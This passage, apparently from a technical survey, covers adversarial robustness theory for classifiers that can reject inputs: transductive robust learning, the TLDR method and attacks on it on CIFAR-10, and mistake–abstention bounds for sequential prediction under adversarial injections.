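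It is also uncertain how many directions an attacker can move the features in. The guarantee requires that large movements be confined to a small part of feature space. But a CIFAR-10 image has six times as many entries as these networks have features, so small changes to an image could in principle move its features in every direction.

The model may suit some attackers outside image recognition better. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a public system that rates companies as good or bad places to work. If the system uses the ratio of managers to other staff, a company can change that ratio freely by handing out new job titles, without treating anyone better. The company controls a few such quantities but doesn't decide how they affect the features. If the system must be deployed before anyone has seen how companies manipulate it, its designer can't learn in advance the directions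 in which manipulation will move the features. A system that declines to rate companies unlike any it has seen would then resist manipulation in most directions, but it would also leave some honest, unusual companies without a rating.

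## Does seeing the test inputs in advance make rejection more useful?

Seeing the test inputs in advance seems to add little to rejection when perturbations are small. The main theoretical argument for combining the two was that it greatly reduced the number of training examples needed, but a 2026 result removed most of that advantage. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, training on the test images raised robust accuracy with detection by only 1.4 percentage points. Seeing the test inputs matters more when an attacker can submit any input.

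### The transductive setting

In transductive learning, the learner receives a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs along with the training examples, and only has to label that batch. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, added an attacker to this setting:

1. The same distribution produces n labelled training examples and n test inputs.
2. The attacker, who knows all of these, the true labels and the learning method, moves each test input by up to ε.
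3. The learner sees the training examples and the altered test inputs, and returns a label for each test input.

The risk is the expected share of the batch that the learner mislabels when the attacker chooses the most damaging changes. If the learner may also reject inputs, Palumbo and colleagues count an error when it accepts an input and mislabels it, or when it rejects an input that the attacker left unaltered.

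The attacker must commit to one version of each test input before the learner trains on the batch. In the ordinary setting, the classifier is already fixed, and the attacker can search for its errors around each input separately.

Without an attacker, seeing the test inputs in advance hardly matters, because a learner that doesn't see them can set aside half of its training inputs and treat them, together with the new input, as a test batch. This fails under attack because the learner doesn't know how the attacker would have altered the inputs it set aside.

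### How many training examples each setting needs

Rejection alone can't greatly reduce the amount of data needed, because Tramèr's detector-to-classifier construction uses no extra examples. Transduction changes how the classifier is learned. Montasser and colleagues' learner picks any classifier h in a given class that gives the right label everywhere within ε of each training input and whose label doesn't change within ε of any altered test input. The clean version of a test input lies within ε of the altered one, so h gives both the same label. It therefore makes exactly as many errors on the attacked batch as on the clean batch.

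A counting argument limits these errors. Pool the 2n clean inputs and split them at random into a training half and a test half. If a labelling has k errors, the chance that all of them land in the test half is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A class with VC dimension d can label the 2n inputs in at most about (2n)ᵈ ways. Multiplying these gives the result that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\text{share of errors}\ \le\ \frac{d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\gamma)}{n}$$

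For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the learner mislabels at most 1.5% of the batch with 99% probability. The bound is too weak to explain results on images. Even for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, with d = 3,073 and 50,000 training images, the bound exceeds 100%.

The learner also needs the classes to be farther apart than an ordinary learner does. An altered input can be ε away from the clean one, and h must give the same label to every point within ε of that altered input. Such a classifier is guaranteed to exist only if some classifier in the hypothesis class is robust to perturbations of size 2ε.

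In the earlier example, the clean inputs are at 0 (label A) and 4 (label B). If the class is all cutoffs on the line, a cutoff at 2 withstands perturbations of any radius below 2. But if an attacker with radius 1.5 moves 0 to 1.5 and 4 to 2.5, the transductive learner needs a cutoff that keeps the label constant within 1.5 of each moved input, which means from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 4. No cutoff that labels the training inputs correctly meets this requirement, so the learner finds no suitable cutoff, although the one at 2 would have labelled both moved inputs correctly.

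Palumbo and colleagues compared the guarantees for the different settings. The table gives the main term of each error bound, without constants. The last column assumes that the class contains a plain classifier that makes no errors at radius 8/255.

| Setting | What the class must contain | Main term of the error bound | Radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | A plain classifier robust at ε | 2ᵈ log n / n | 8/255 |
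| Rejection only | A detector robust at ε | 2^D log n / n | 16/255 |
| Transduction only | A plain classifier robust at 2ε | d log n / n | 4/255 |
| Transduction and rejection | A plain classifier robust at 2ε/3 | d log n / n | 12/255, if the learner finds a suitable classifier |

In the second row, D is a VC dimension that covers both the labels and the rejection rule, so it is usually larger than d. The 16/255 figure is based on the assumption that the available detectors include the ones that Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction produces.

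The exponential terms in the bound for ordinary learning suggest that transduction needs far fewer examples, but they don't prove it. With d = 10, transduction guarantees 1.5% error with 10,000 examples, while the bound for ordinary learning gives the same guarantee only with about 1.4 million. Both are upper bounds, so they show that a number of examples is enough, not that fewer would fail. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) likewise describes the exponential bound only as the best one known.

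Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 bound for ordinary learning has no exponential term. Combining their learner with Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction gives a detector that requires a number of examples proportional to d and no advance access to the test inputs. In the table's example, this detector is robust at 16/255, compared with 12/255 for transduction and rejection together. For perturbations of limited size, the bounds therefore no longer favour transduction when a perfectly robust classifier exists. However, Montasser and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the attacker also alters the training inputs.

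If no classifier in the class is perfect, the transductive bound is at least twice the lowest robust risk in the class at radius 2ε. If that risk is 10%, the bound can't guarantee an error below about 20%, however many examples the learner has.

Even when the learner sees the test inputs in advance, rejection lets it withstand perturbations at most twice as large, apart from a possible doubling of the error rate. Suppose a transductive detector makes errors on at most a share β of a batch, however an attacker changes the inputs by up to ε. Given a batch altered by up to ε/2, a slow plain learner can search all the batches within another ε/2 of it and pick the one on which the detector rejects the fewest inputs. The detector rejects at most a share β of the clean batch, which is one of the candidates, so it rejects at most that share of the chosen batch too. Every input in the chosen batch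 is within ε of its clean version, so the detector accepts a wrong label on at most a share β. If the plain learner uses the detector's labels and guesses on the rejected inputs, its error is at most 2β.

### The point a third of the way along

Palumbo and colleagues combine transduction with the rule that rejects inputs near a decision boundary. Let the attacker move a clean test input x to z, at most ε away, and let q be the point a third of the way from x to z. Then q is at most ε/3 from x and at most 2ε/3 from z. The proof has three steps:

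1. **Find a classifier that is robust at q.** Imagine a weaker attacker who moves each test input only as far as q. If the class contains a classifier robust at 2ε/3, then Montasser and colleagues' theorem applies at radius ε/3. It provides a classifier h whose label doesn't change within ε/3 of any q, and which mislabels only a small share of these points.
2. **Reject near the boundary.** The detector returns h's label for z if h gives that label to every point within ε/3 of z. Otherwise it rejects z.
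3. **Compare z with q.** Suppose h labels q correctly. The point m halfway between q and z is within ε/3 of both, so h gives m the true label too. If the detector accepts z, then h gives z and m the same label, which is the true one. If it rejects z, that is an error only if the attacker left the input unaltered. But then x, q and z are the same point, h's label doesn't change within ε/3 of it, and the detector accepts it.

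The detector therefore errs only where h mislabels q, and the bound for the weaker attacker also holds at the full radius. If the class contains a classifier robust at 2ε, this argument covers perturbations of up to 3ε, compared with ε for transduction alone.

The argument splits the distance into thirds, from x to q, from q to m, and from m to z. It does not use a halfway point because Tramèr's rule, which doubles the radius, needs a classifier that is robust everywhere within ε/2 of x. The transductive theorem guarantees only that h's label is constant around the particular point q.

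The learner sees z but not x, so it doesn't know where q is. To be safe, it has to find a classifier whose label doesn't change anywhere within ε of z, since that region covers everything within ε/3 of any possible q. Such a classifier is guaranteed to exist only if the class contains one that is robust at 2ε, which is the same condition as for transduction alone. Under the weaker condition in the table, the learner may not find one. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, lists the two conditions separately.

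A classifier that passes this stricter test has no boundary within ε of any test input, so the detector built from it accepts the whole batch. Rejection is possible only in an exceptional case that the revised proof adds, in which the data leave a single candidate.

In the revised paper's example of this case, the clean inputs are −1 and 1, with different labels, and the hypothesis class contains only cutoffs at whole numbers. Only the cutoff at 0 classifies both inputs correctly under every perturbation smaller than 1/2. Rejecting everything within 1/2 of that cutoff gives a detector that withstands every perturbation smaller than 1.5. Without rejection, the attacker can move every test input to 0, and no transductive learner does better than guessing. But one training example with each label is enough to determine the cutoff, so an ordinary detector would do just as well without seeing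 the test inputs.

### Tests on images

The practical version of the method, TLDR, also has two stages. It first trains a network adversarially on the labelled training images, with an extra penalty if the network's label for a test image changes within the attack radius. It then rejects a test image if projected gradient descent finds a differently labelled image within ε/4 of it, a slightly smaller radius than the ε/3 in the theory. TLDR has to repeat the training for each new batch, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, so Palumbo and colleagues recommend it for large batches when results aren't needed quickly.

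An attacker can't aim directly at the final network, because that network doesn't exist until the learner has seen the attacked images. Palumbo and colleagues based their test on GMSA, an attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In each round, the attacker trains a copy of the defence on the current altered images, then alters the images again to fool all the copies so far. Palumbo and colleagues ran ten rounds and changed the objective to

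$$\text{classification loss at }z\ +\ \lambda\,\|z-p(z)\|$$

where p(z) is the point within the rejection radius at which the network's two highest probabilities are closest. Increasing the distance to p(z) pushes the image away from the decision boundary, so that the detector accepts it. The attack also leaves an image unaltered if the copies fail more often on the clean version.

The new objective made the attack much stronger. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, TLDR's robust accuracy with detection was 85.3% against GMSA with its usual objective, 75.6% against AutoAttack aimed at a substitute network, and 73.9% against the adapted attack.

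Palumbo and colleagues compared this 73.9% with 66.6% for the best plain classifier at the time, but TLDR gets credit for rejecting an altered image, while a plain classifier has to label it correctly. The attacker also knew the plain classifier's exact weights but could only train copies of TLDR. However, TLDR had the disadvantage of using a small network, ResNet-20.

They also noted that TLDR stays below 79%, which they called a theoretical upper bound. That figure is actually the robust accuracy of the best plain classifier Tramèr knew of at 4/255, so it does not rule out a higher one. With a larger network, the 2024 version reports 81.6%, against 71.1% for the best plain classifier it lists. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures are 57.9% and 42.7%.

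Removing parts of TLDR separates the effect of rejection from the effect of training on the test images. The table gives robust accuracy. For networks that can reject, rejecting an altered image counts as a success. The MNIST tests used a perturbation radius of 0.3.

| Rejection | Trained on test images | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.6% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 51.6% | 90.0% |
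| Yes | No | 72.5% | 97.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 73.9% | 96.7% |

Nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from rejection. Training on the test images raises accuracy there by 1.4 points, and only when the classifier can reject inputs. On MNIST, it lowers accuracy with or without rejection.

Hiding the final network from the attacker may have helped more. An adversarially trained network with rejection had a robust accuracy of 63.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew its weights, compared with 72.5% for the method in the third row. Neither used the test images, but the method in the third row makes random choices during training that the attacker doesn't know. The size of this effect is uncertain because the same paper also reports 45.8% for a fixed network with rejection under the same kind of attack, and doesn't explain the difference.

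The 2024 version also tested rejection without using the test images and came close to the full factor of two. A ResNet-20 trained at 4/255 had 56.4% robust accuracy at that radius without rejection, and the same accuracy at 8/255 with it. For a larger network, the figures were 60.2% and 60.1%. Without rejection, a ResNet-20 trained at 8/255 reached 47.8% at that radius, so rejection added 8.6 points, about as much as CPR did in the tests by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues. These figures were measured only against projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack could lower them.

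### When test inputs can be anything

Transduction and rejection are both necessary if the attacker can submit any input, however different from the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner can't know the labels of inputs far from its training data, so it has to be able to reject them. It also has to see the test batch, because an attacker who finds a single error could otherwise submit it over and over. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs, rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search. The share of errors in the batch and the false-rejection rate are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee much better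 for arbitrary inputs. Rejectron may reject any number of altered inputs, so it could reject an entire batch if the attacker had replaced all of it. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked a version of Rejectron on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 14.5% at a setting where it rejected nothing, and close to zero at other settings.

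## What does rejection gain when adversarial inputs are mixed into a stream?

When an attacker mixes inputs into a stream, rejection can reduce the number of mistakes from one per round to a few dozen in a million rounds. A gain of this size is possible on every task with a small VC dimension if the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs. If it doesn't, the errors on some tasks must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

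### Inserted inputs with truthful labels

The model comes from Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. The learner has no clean training set and can't see later inputs in advance. Before the stream starts, the attacker picks a clean distribution and a true labelling function f* from a known class of two-label classifiers. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

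1. The attacker decides whether to insert an input, and may choose any input at all. Otherwise the round is clean, and its input is a random draw from the clean distribution. The attacker has to decide before seeing that draw.
2. The learner answers 0, 1 or ⊥.
3. The learner finds out the true label, which is f*(x) even for an inserted input x. It never finds out whether the round was clean.

A wrong label counts as a mistake in any round, but a rejection counts as an error only in a clean round. The attacker may insert any number of inputs, and the learner can reject them all without penalty. The learner can count its mistakes but not its false rejections. It trains on the same stream it labels, so an inserted input can cause a wrong label in the current round and also serve as misleading training data.

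The assumption that the learner sees the true label even after a rejection fits some uses better than others. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that guesses how a yes-or-no condition in a program will turn out, so that it can start the next piece of work early. If the computer waits instead, it learns the answer when the program evaluates the condition. A wrong guess wastes work, and waiting on an ordinary program loses the speed-up.

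### Thresholds with and without rejection

Suppose f* is a threshold classifier on the numbers between 0 and 1, with the label 1 from some cutoff upward. A learner without a reject option can be wrong in every round. The attacker first inserts 0.5. If the learner answers 1, it is wrong for any cutoff above 0.5, so the attacker inserts 0.75 next. If the learner then answers 0, both answers are wrong for any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.75, so the attacker inserts 0.625. Each round halves the interval of cutoffs for which every answer so far was wrong, but some cutoff always remains.

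If the learner's answers are predictable, the attacker can work out this cutoff before the stream starts. If the learner randomizes its answers, a randomly chosen cutoff still makes it wrong in half of these rounds on average. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes an attacker can force in this way. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

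A learner with a reject option can avoid all mistakes by rejecting every input between the highest number it has seen labeled 0 and the lowest it has seen labeled 1. Outside this interval, the examples it has already seen determine the label.

The learner also makes few false rejections. It can reject the i-th clean input only if that input is closer to the cutoff than every earlier clean input on the same side. At most two of the first i clean inputs are the closest on their side, and each of the i is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of rejecting the i-th is at most 2/i. Inserted inputs can't push the probability above this bound, because their labels are truthful and can only shrink the uncertain interval. Adding up 2/i over a million clean rounds gives fewer than 29 false rejections on average.

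A learner that rejects whenever the label is uncertain fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose f* labels everything inside one interval 1 and everything outside it 0. As long as every label so far has been 0, a tiny interval could contain any new input, so the learner rejects every new input.

Goel and colleagues describe a better rule for such classes. The learner looks at the nearest earlier input on each side of the new one, treating the ends of the line as labeled 0. If the two labels agree, it returns that label, and otherwise it rejects. The first time an input lands inside the interval, the learner wrongly answers 0, but this mistake reveals where the interval is. With a single interval, it makes at most one mistake and has at most about twice as many false rejections as the threshold learner. A learner can therefore do better by accepting a few mistakes if it gets enough information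 from each one.

### Shattering probability

For general classes, the learner needs to measure how much it learns from each mistake. Let V be the set of classifiers consistent with the labels the learner has used so far. The shattering probability ρₖ(V) is the probability that the classifiers in V can label k random clean inputs in all 2ᵏ ways. It is zero whenever k exceeds the VC dimension d. For thresholds with clean inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, ρ₁ is the length of the uncertain interval.

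The 2023 learner knows the clean distribution, so it can calculate these probabilities. It starts at level k = d and handles an input x as follows:

1. It calculates ρₖ for the classifiers in V that label x as 0, and again for those that label x as 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of ρₖ(V), it rejects x. Otherwise it returns the label with the larger value.
3. It removes from V every classifier that gets x wrong. If ρₖ(V) is now at most T⁻ᵏ, it moves down to level k − 1.

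At the last level, it rejects every input whose label is uncertain.

After a mistake, only the group of classifiers with the smaller value remains, so ρₖ falls to less than 0.6 times what it was. Since ρₖ starts at 1 or less and the level ends when it reaches T⁻ᵏ, the number of mistakes at level k is at most proportional to k log T. Adding up the levels gives a total of order d² log T.

False rejections are rare because the learner rejects x only when both values are large, meaning that V can label many groups of k inputs in every way whichever label x has. Adding x to any of these groups gives a group of k + 1 inputs that V can also label in every way. By the time the learner reaches level k, V can do this for a random group of k + 1 clean inputs with probability at most T⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The learner therefore rejects a clean input with probability at most 5/T, or about five times per level over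 the whole stream. Goel and colleagues' bound on false rejections across all levels is 6d.

### One potential for all levels

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow in proportion to d, not d². Blanchard and colleagues proved this in 2026. The extra factor of d came from starting a new count of mistakes at every level, so they combined all the levels into one weighted potential:

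$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V)$$

Here ρ₀ is 1 as long as V contains at least one classifier, and β is a positive number the designer chooses. The learner calculates the potential P₀ of the classifiers in V that label x as 0, and the potential P₁ of those that label it as 1. It rejects x if both potentials are more than three quarters of Θ(V), and otherwise returns the label with the larger potential. It updates V only after a mistake.

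The mistake bound follows from how far the potential can fall. After a mistake, V keeps only the classifiers with the smaller potential, which is at most 3/4 of the old one. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ. It never falls below 1, because f* always stays in V. After M mistakes,

$$1\le\left(\tfrac34\right)^{M}(1+\beta)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

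This holds for every stream, not just on average.

To bound the false rejections, let σₖ(x) be the probability that V can label x together with k random clean inputs in every way. A group of inputs that V can label in every way under both labels of x forms such a larger group with x. Counting these groups gives

$$P_0+P_1\le\Theta_\beta(V)+\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta^k\sigma_k(x)$$

If the learner rejects x, the left side is more than 1.5 Θ(V), so the last sum must exceed half of Θ(V). But for a random clean x, the average of σₖ(x) is ρₖ₊₁(V), and the average of the sum is therefore

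$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta^k\rho_{k+1}(V)=\frac1\beta\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta^j\rho_j(V)\le\frac{\Theta_\beta(V)}{\beta}$$

A non-negative quantity with this average exceeds Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of false rejections is at most 2T/β.

For thresholds, d = 1 and the potential is 1 + βρ₁. With a million rounds and β = 10⁶, the bounds are

$$M\le\frac{\log(1{,}000{,}001)}{\log(4/3)}\approx48.02\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2T}{\beta}=2$$

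The learner therefore makes at most 48 mistakes and, in expectation, at most two false rejections. If clean inputs are spread evenly, an attacker who always inserts the midpoint of the uncertain interval can cause 20 mistakes. By then the interval is less than a millionth of its original length, and the learner rejects the next midpoint. This adds little risk of false rejection, because a clean input almost never lands in so short an interval.

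Raising β increases the mistake bound only slightly. At β = 10⁸, the bound rises to 64, while the expected number of false rejections falls to 0.02. For d = 10 and β = 10⁶, the new bounds are 480 mistakes and two false rejections, compared with nearly 1,500 and up to 60 under the 2023 argument.

Both guarantees hold even if the attacker reacts to everything that has happened so far. Blanchard and colleagues' learner also doesn't need the true label after a rejection, since it learns only from mistakes. This matters in medical diagnosis, for example, where a system that declines to answer may never receive the correct diagnosis.

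The potential isn't needed for thresholds alone, because the learner that rejects every uncertain input makes no mistakes, has fewer than 29 expected false rejections and doesn't have to know the clean distribution. The potential is useful because it works for every class with a finite VC dimension.

### Why an unknown distribution is harder

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution might try to estimate shattering probabilities from earlier inputs, but the attacker chose some of them. To estimate ρ₁, the learner could use the fraction of earlier inputs whose labels the other inputs don't determine. Suppose the stream has contained ten clean numbers, five on each side of a cutoff. The others determine every label except those of the two numbers closest to the cutoff, so the estimate is 2/10. If the attacker inserts 990 copies of the lowest number, the estimate falls to 2/1,000,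 although the clean distribution and the uncertain interval haven't changed.

Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which every learner that doesn't know the distribution makes at least order √T mistakes and false rejections in total.

Their example uses a tree in which, for a million rounds, each node has 1,000 children. The function f* assigns 1 to the nodes on one hidden path from the root and 0 to all other nodes. The class of such functions has VC dimension 1 because two nodes on different branches can't both be labeled 1, and if one node is above another, the lower one can't be 1 while the upper one is 0.

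The stream has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of the next node on the hidden path, and exactly one of these children has the label 1. Until that child appears, each child that the learner hasn't seen before has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the label 1. The attacker picks one block at random to be clean and inserts the inputs of all the others. The blocks look alike, so a rejection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the clean block and being false.

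Every uncertain input therefore adds at least 1/1,000 of an error on average, whether the learner answers or rejects. Each block contains about 430 uncertain inputs, so they add about 430 errors over the whole stream. A learner given the clean distribution could identify the clean block and reject the uncertain inputs in all the others without adding any errors.

Thresholds also have VC dimension 1 but don't suffer this loss. The √T bound concerns the worst class of that dimension, not every class.

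### From T^(3/4) to √T

For an unknown distribution, the 2023 paper gave learners only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, with errors of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of dimensions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Its method combines many weak learners that use different parts of the stream. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the method makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) false rejections, ignoring logarithmic factors. At α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4).

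Blanchard and colleagues improved this to T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) false rejections, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. For fixed d, a learner limited to about √T mistakes now has on the order of √T false rejections, compared with T^(5/6) for the earlier method. Balancing the two kinds of error for each d gives a total of order √(dT).

They replaced the shattering probabilities with a count of free groups of earlier inputs. A group is free if the class can still label it in every possible way when all the other earlier inputs keep their true labels. The simplest version of the potential adds up βᵏ over all free groups, where k is the size of the group. Unlike a share, this total doesn't shrink when the attacker adds copies of an input whose label was already settled. The learner then applies the same three-quarters rule.

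This potential can grow, but a new input multiplies it by at most 1 + β, while a mistake still reduces it to 3/4 or less. It starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so

$$1\le\left(\tfrac34\right)^{M}(1+\beta)^{T-M}$$

For small β, this allows about 3.5βT mistakes.

The bound on false rejections relies on the clean inputs being equally likely to arrive in any order. Blanchard and colleagues considered moving each input in a history, in turn, to the end. The learner would reject at most about 2d/β of them there, however long the history is. It therefore rejects the i-th clean input with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

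With a million rounds, d = 1 and β = 0.001, these bounds allow about 3,500 mistakes and 14,500 false rejections. The final method gives older inputs more weight, so the learner resolves old uncertainties first. This removes a factor of log T from the bound on false rejections.

They also proved that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which a learner with at most A expected false rejections must make, on average, at least

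$$\frac{1}{1024}\min\left(\frac{dT}{A},\,T\right)$$

mistakes against some attacker, for A up to T/32. The proof runs d copies of the tree task at once. The match is in the rate of growth, not in the actual numbers. At T = 10⁶, d = 1 and A = 1,000, this formula guarantees only about one mistake.

### Attackers who react to the stream

Blanchard and colleagues' √(dT) result assumes an oblivious attacker, who chooses all the insertions and their positions before the stream starts. An adaptive attacker chooses each insertion after seeing the earlier clean inputs and the learner's answers. The reordering argument then fails because reordering the clean inputs would change what the attacker inserts.

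Learning is still possible for some classes. Yu and Blanchard's approach, which Blanchard and colleagues refined, runs many candidate learners, each using a different selection of earlier rounds. At least one selection contains only clean inputs. The main learner can't identify it in advance, but it halves a candidate's weight whenever that candidate's answer proves wrong, and so does almost as well as the candidate that uses only clean inputs. This works if the class doesn't split into too many different versions when a few labels become known, which is true of linear classifiers.

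The table compares the best balanced results for an unknown distribution. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Classes | Attacker | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | Adaptive | √T |
| Yu and Blanchard | Any finite VC dimension d | Oblivious | d²T^(3/4) |
| Edelman and Goel | Linear classifiers in the plane | Adaptive | T^(2/3) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any finite VC dimension d | Oblivious | √(dT) |
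| Blanchard and colleagues | Linear classifiers on p values | Adaptive | p⁵√T |

The last row is better than the third only for extremely long streams, because its full bound on false rejections includes a factor of log⁵T. In the plane, even with a constant factor of 1, that bound exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T passes 10¹⁹.

Edelman and Goel contrast the result for the plane with earlier work by Blum and colleagues, who proved that without rejection, an attacker can prevent robust learning of linear classifiers there by adding truthfully labelled training examples. That attacker can use any number of examples to make the classifier wrong about one chosen input. In a stream, this attack causes only one error, as long as the learner rejects the inserted inputs or labels them correctly.

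Nobody knows whether every class with a finite VC dimension allows a learner whose errors grow more slowly than T against adaptive attackers. The existing methods are also far too slow for most uses. With d = 10 and a million earlier inputs, computing the history potential may require checking about 3 × 10⁵³ groups of ten inputs. Knowing the clean distribution doesn't remove the problem, because estimating the shattering probabilities directly would take a number of clean samples that grows exponentially with d, as Edelman and Goel point out. Blanchard and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem.

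### Corrections and noisy labels

In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) found and corrected errors in the first version of the 2023 paper's treatment of VC dimension 1. On thresholds, the original learner could keep returning the label 1 while its measure of remaining uncertainty stayed the same. Mistakes therefore didn't always reduce that measure, so the proof of the mistake bound failed. The corrected learner answers an uncertain input only with a fixed reference classifier's label, and only if enough earlier inputs support that answer. Heinzler also repaired the proof that limits false rejections. The √T rate still holds up to logarithmic factors, and a revised version of the 2023 paper uses the corrected rule.

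All the results so far assume that labels are never wrong. A single false label could make a learner permanently discard f*. Heinzler studied thresholds when each label is wrong with a fixed probability η below 1/2 and the learner knows the clean distribution. Heinzler's learner rejects every uncertain input, but it waits to discard any cutoffs until it has collected many labels from the middle of the uncertain interval. It then discards only the cutoffs that disagree with these labels much more often than the best cutoff does.

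When some labels are wrong, the learner makes on average at most one more mistake than f* would. Its false rejections grow as log²T over T rounds, though they are still much more common than without noise. With a million rounds and 10% of labels wrong, Heinzler's bound allows about 28,000 false rejections, compared with 29 when every label is correct. The attacker also has less freedom in this setting, because inserted inputs must come from regions where clean inputs can occur.

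### Streams and bounded perturbations

These results neither imply nor contradict the factor-of-two limit on the radius, because the two models define the true label differently. When an attacker perturbs a clean input, the result keeps the original's label, so in the earlier example with clean inputs at 0 and 4, the point 2 has two true labels if the attacker's radius is 2. In a stream, f* gives the point 2 a single label, so the learner may get it wrong once but then knows the answer.

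The models also differ in how errors are counted. Under robust risk, a clean input counts as an error if a fixed classifier fails anywhere within the given radius of it. A stream learner can change after every round, and its bound limits only its total number of mistakes. A learner that will make at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds may at some moment have an error within a small distance of almost every clean input, as Gilmer's network did on the two spheres. An attacker could insert these misclassified inputs into the stream, but each success would count toward the 48.

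A detector that withstands every perturbation within a radius ε offers no protection against an inserted input that is farther than ε from every clean one. The stream guarantees cover such inputs, but only if f* belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the labels are correct.
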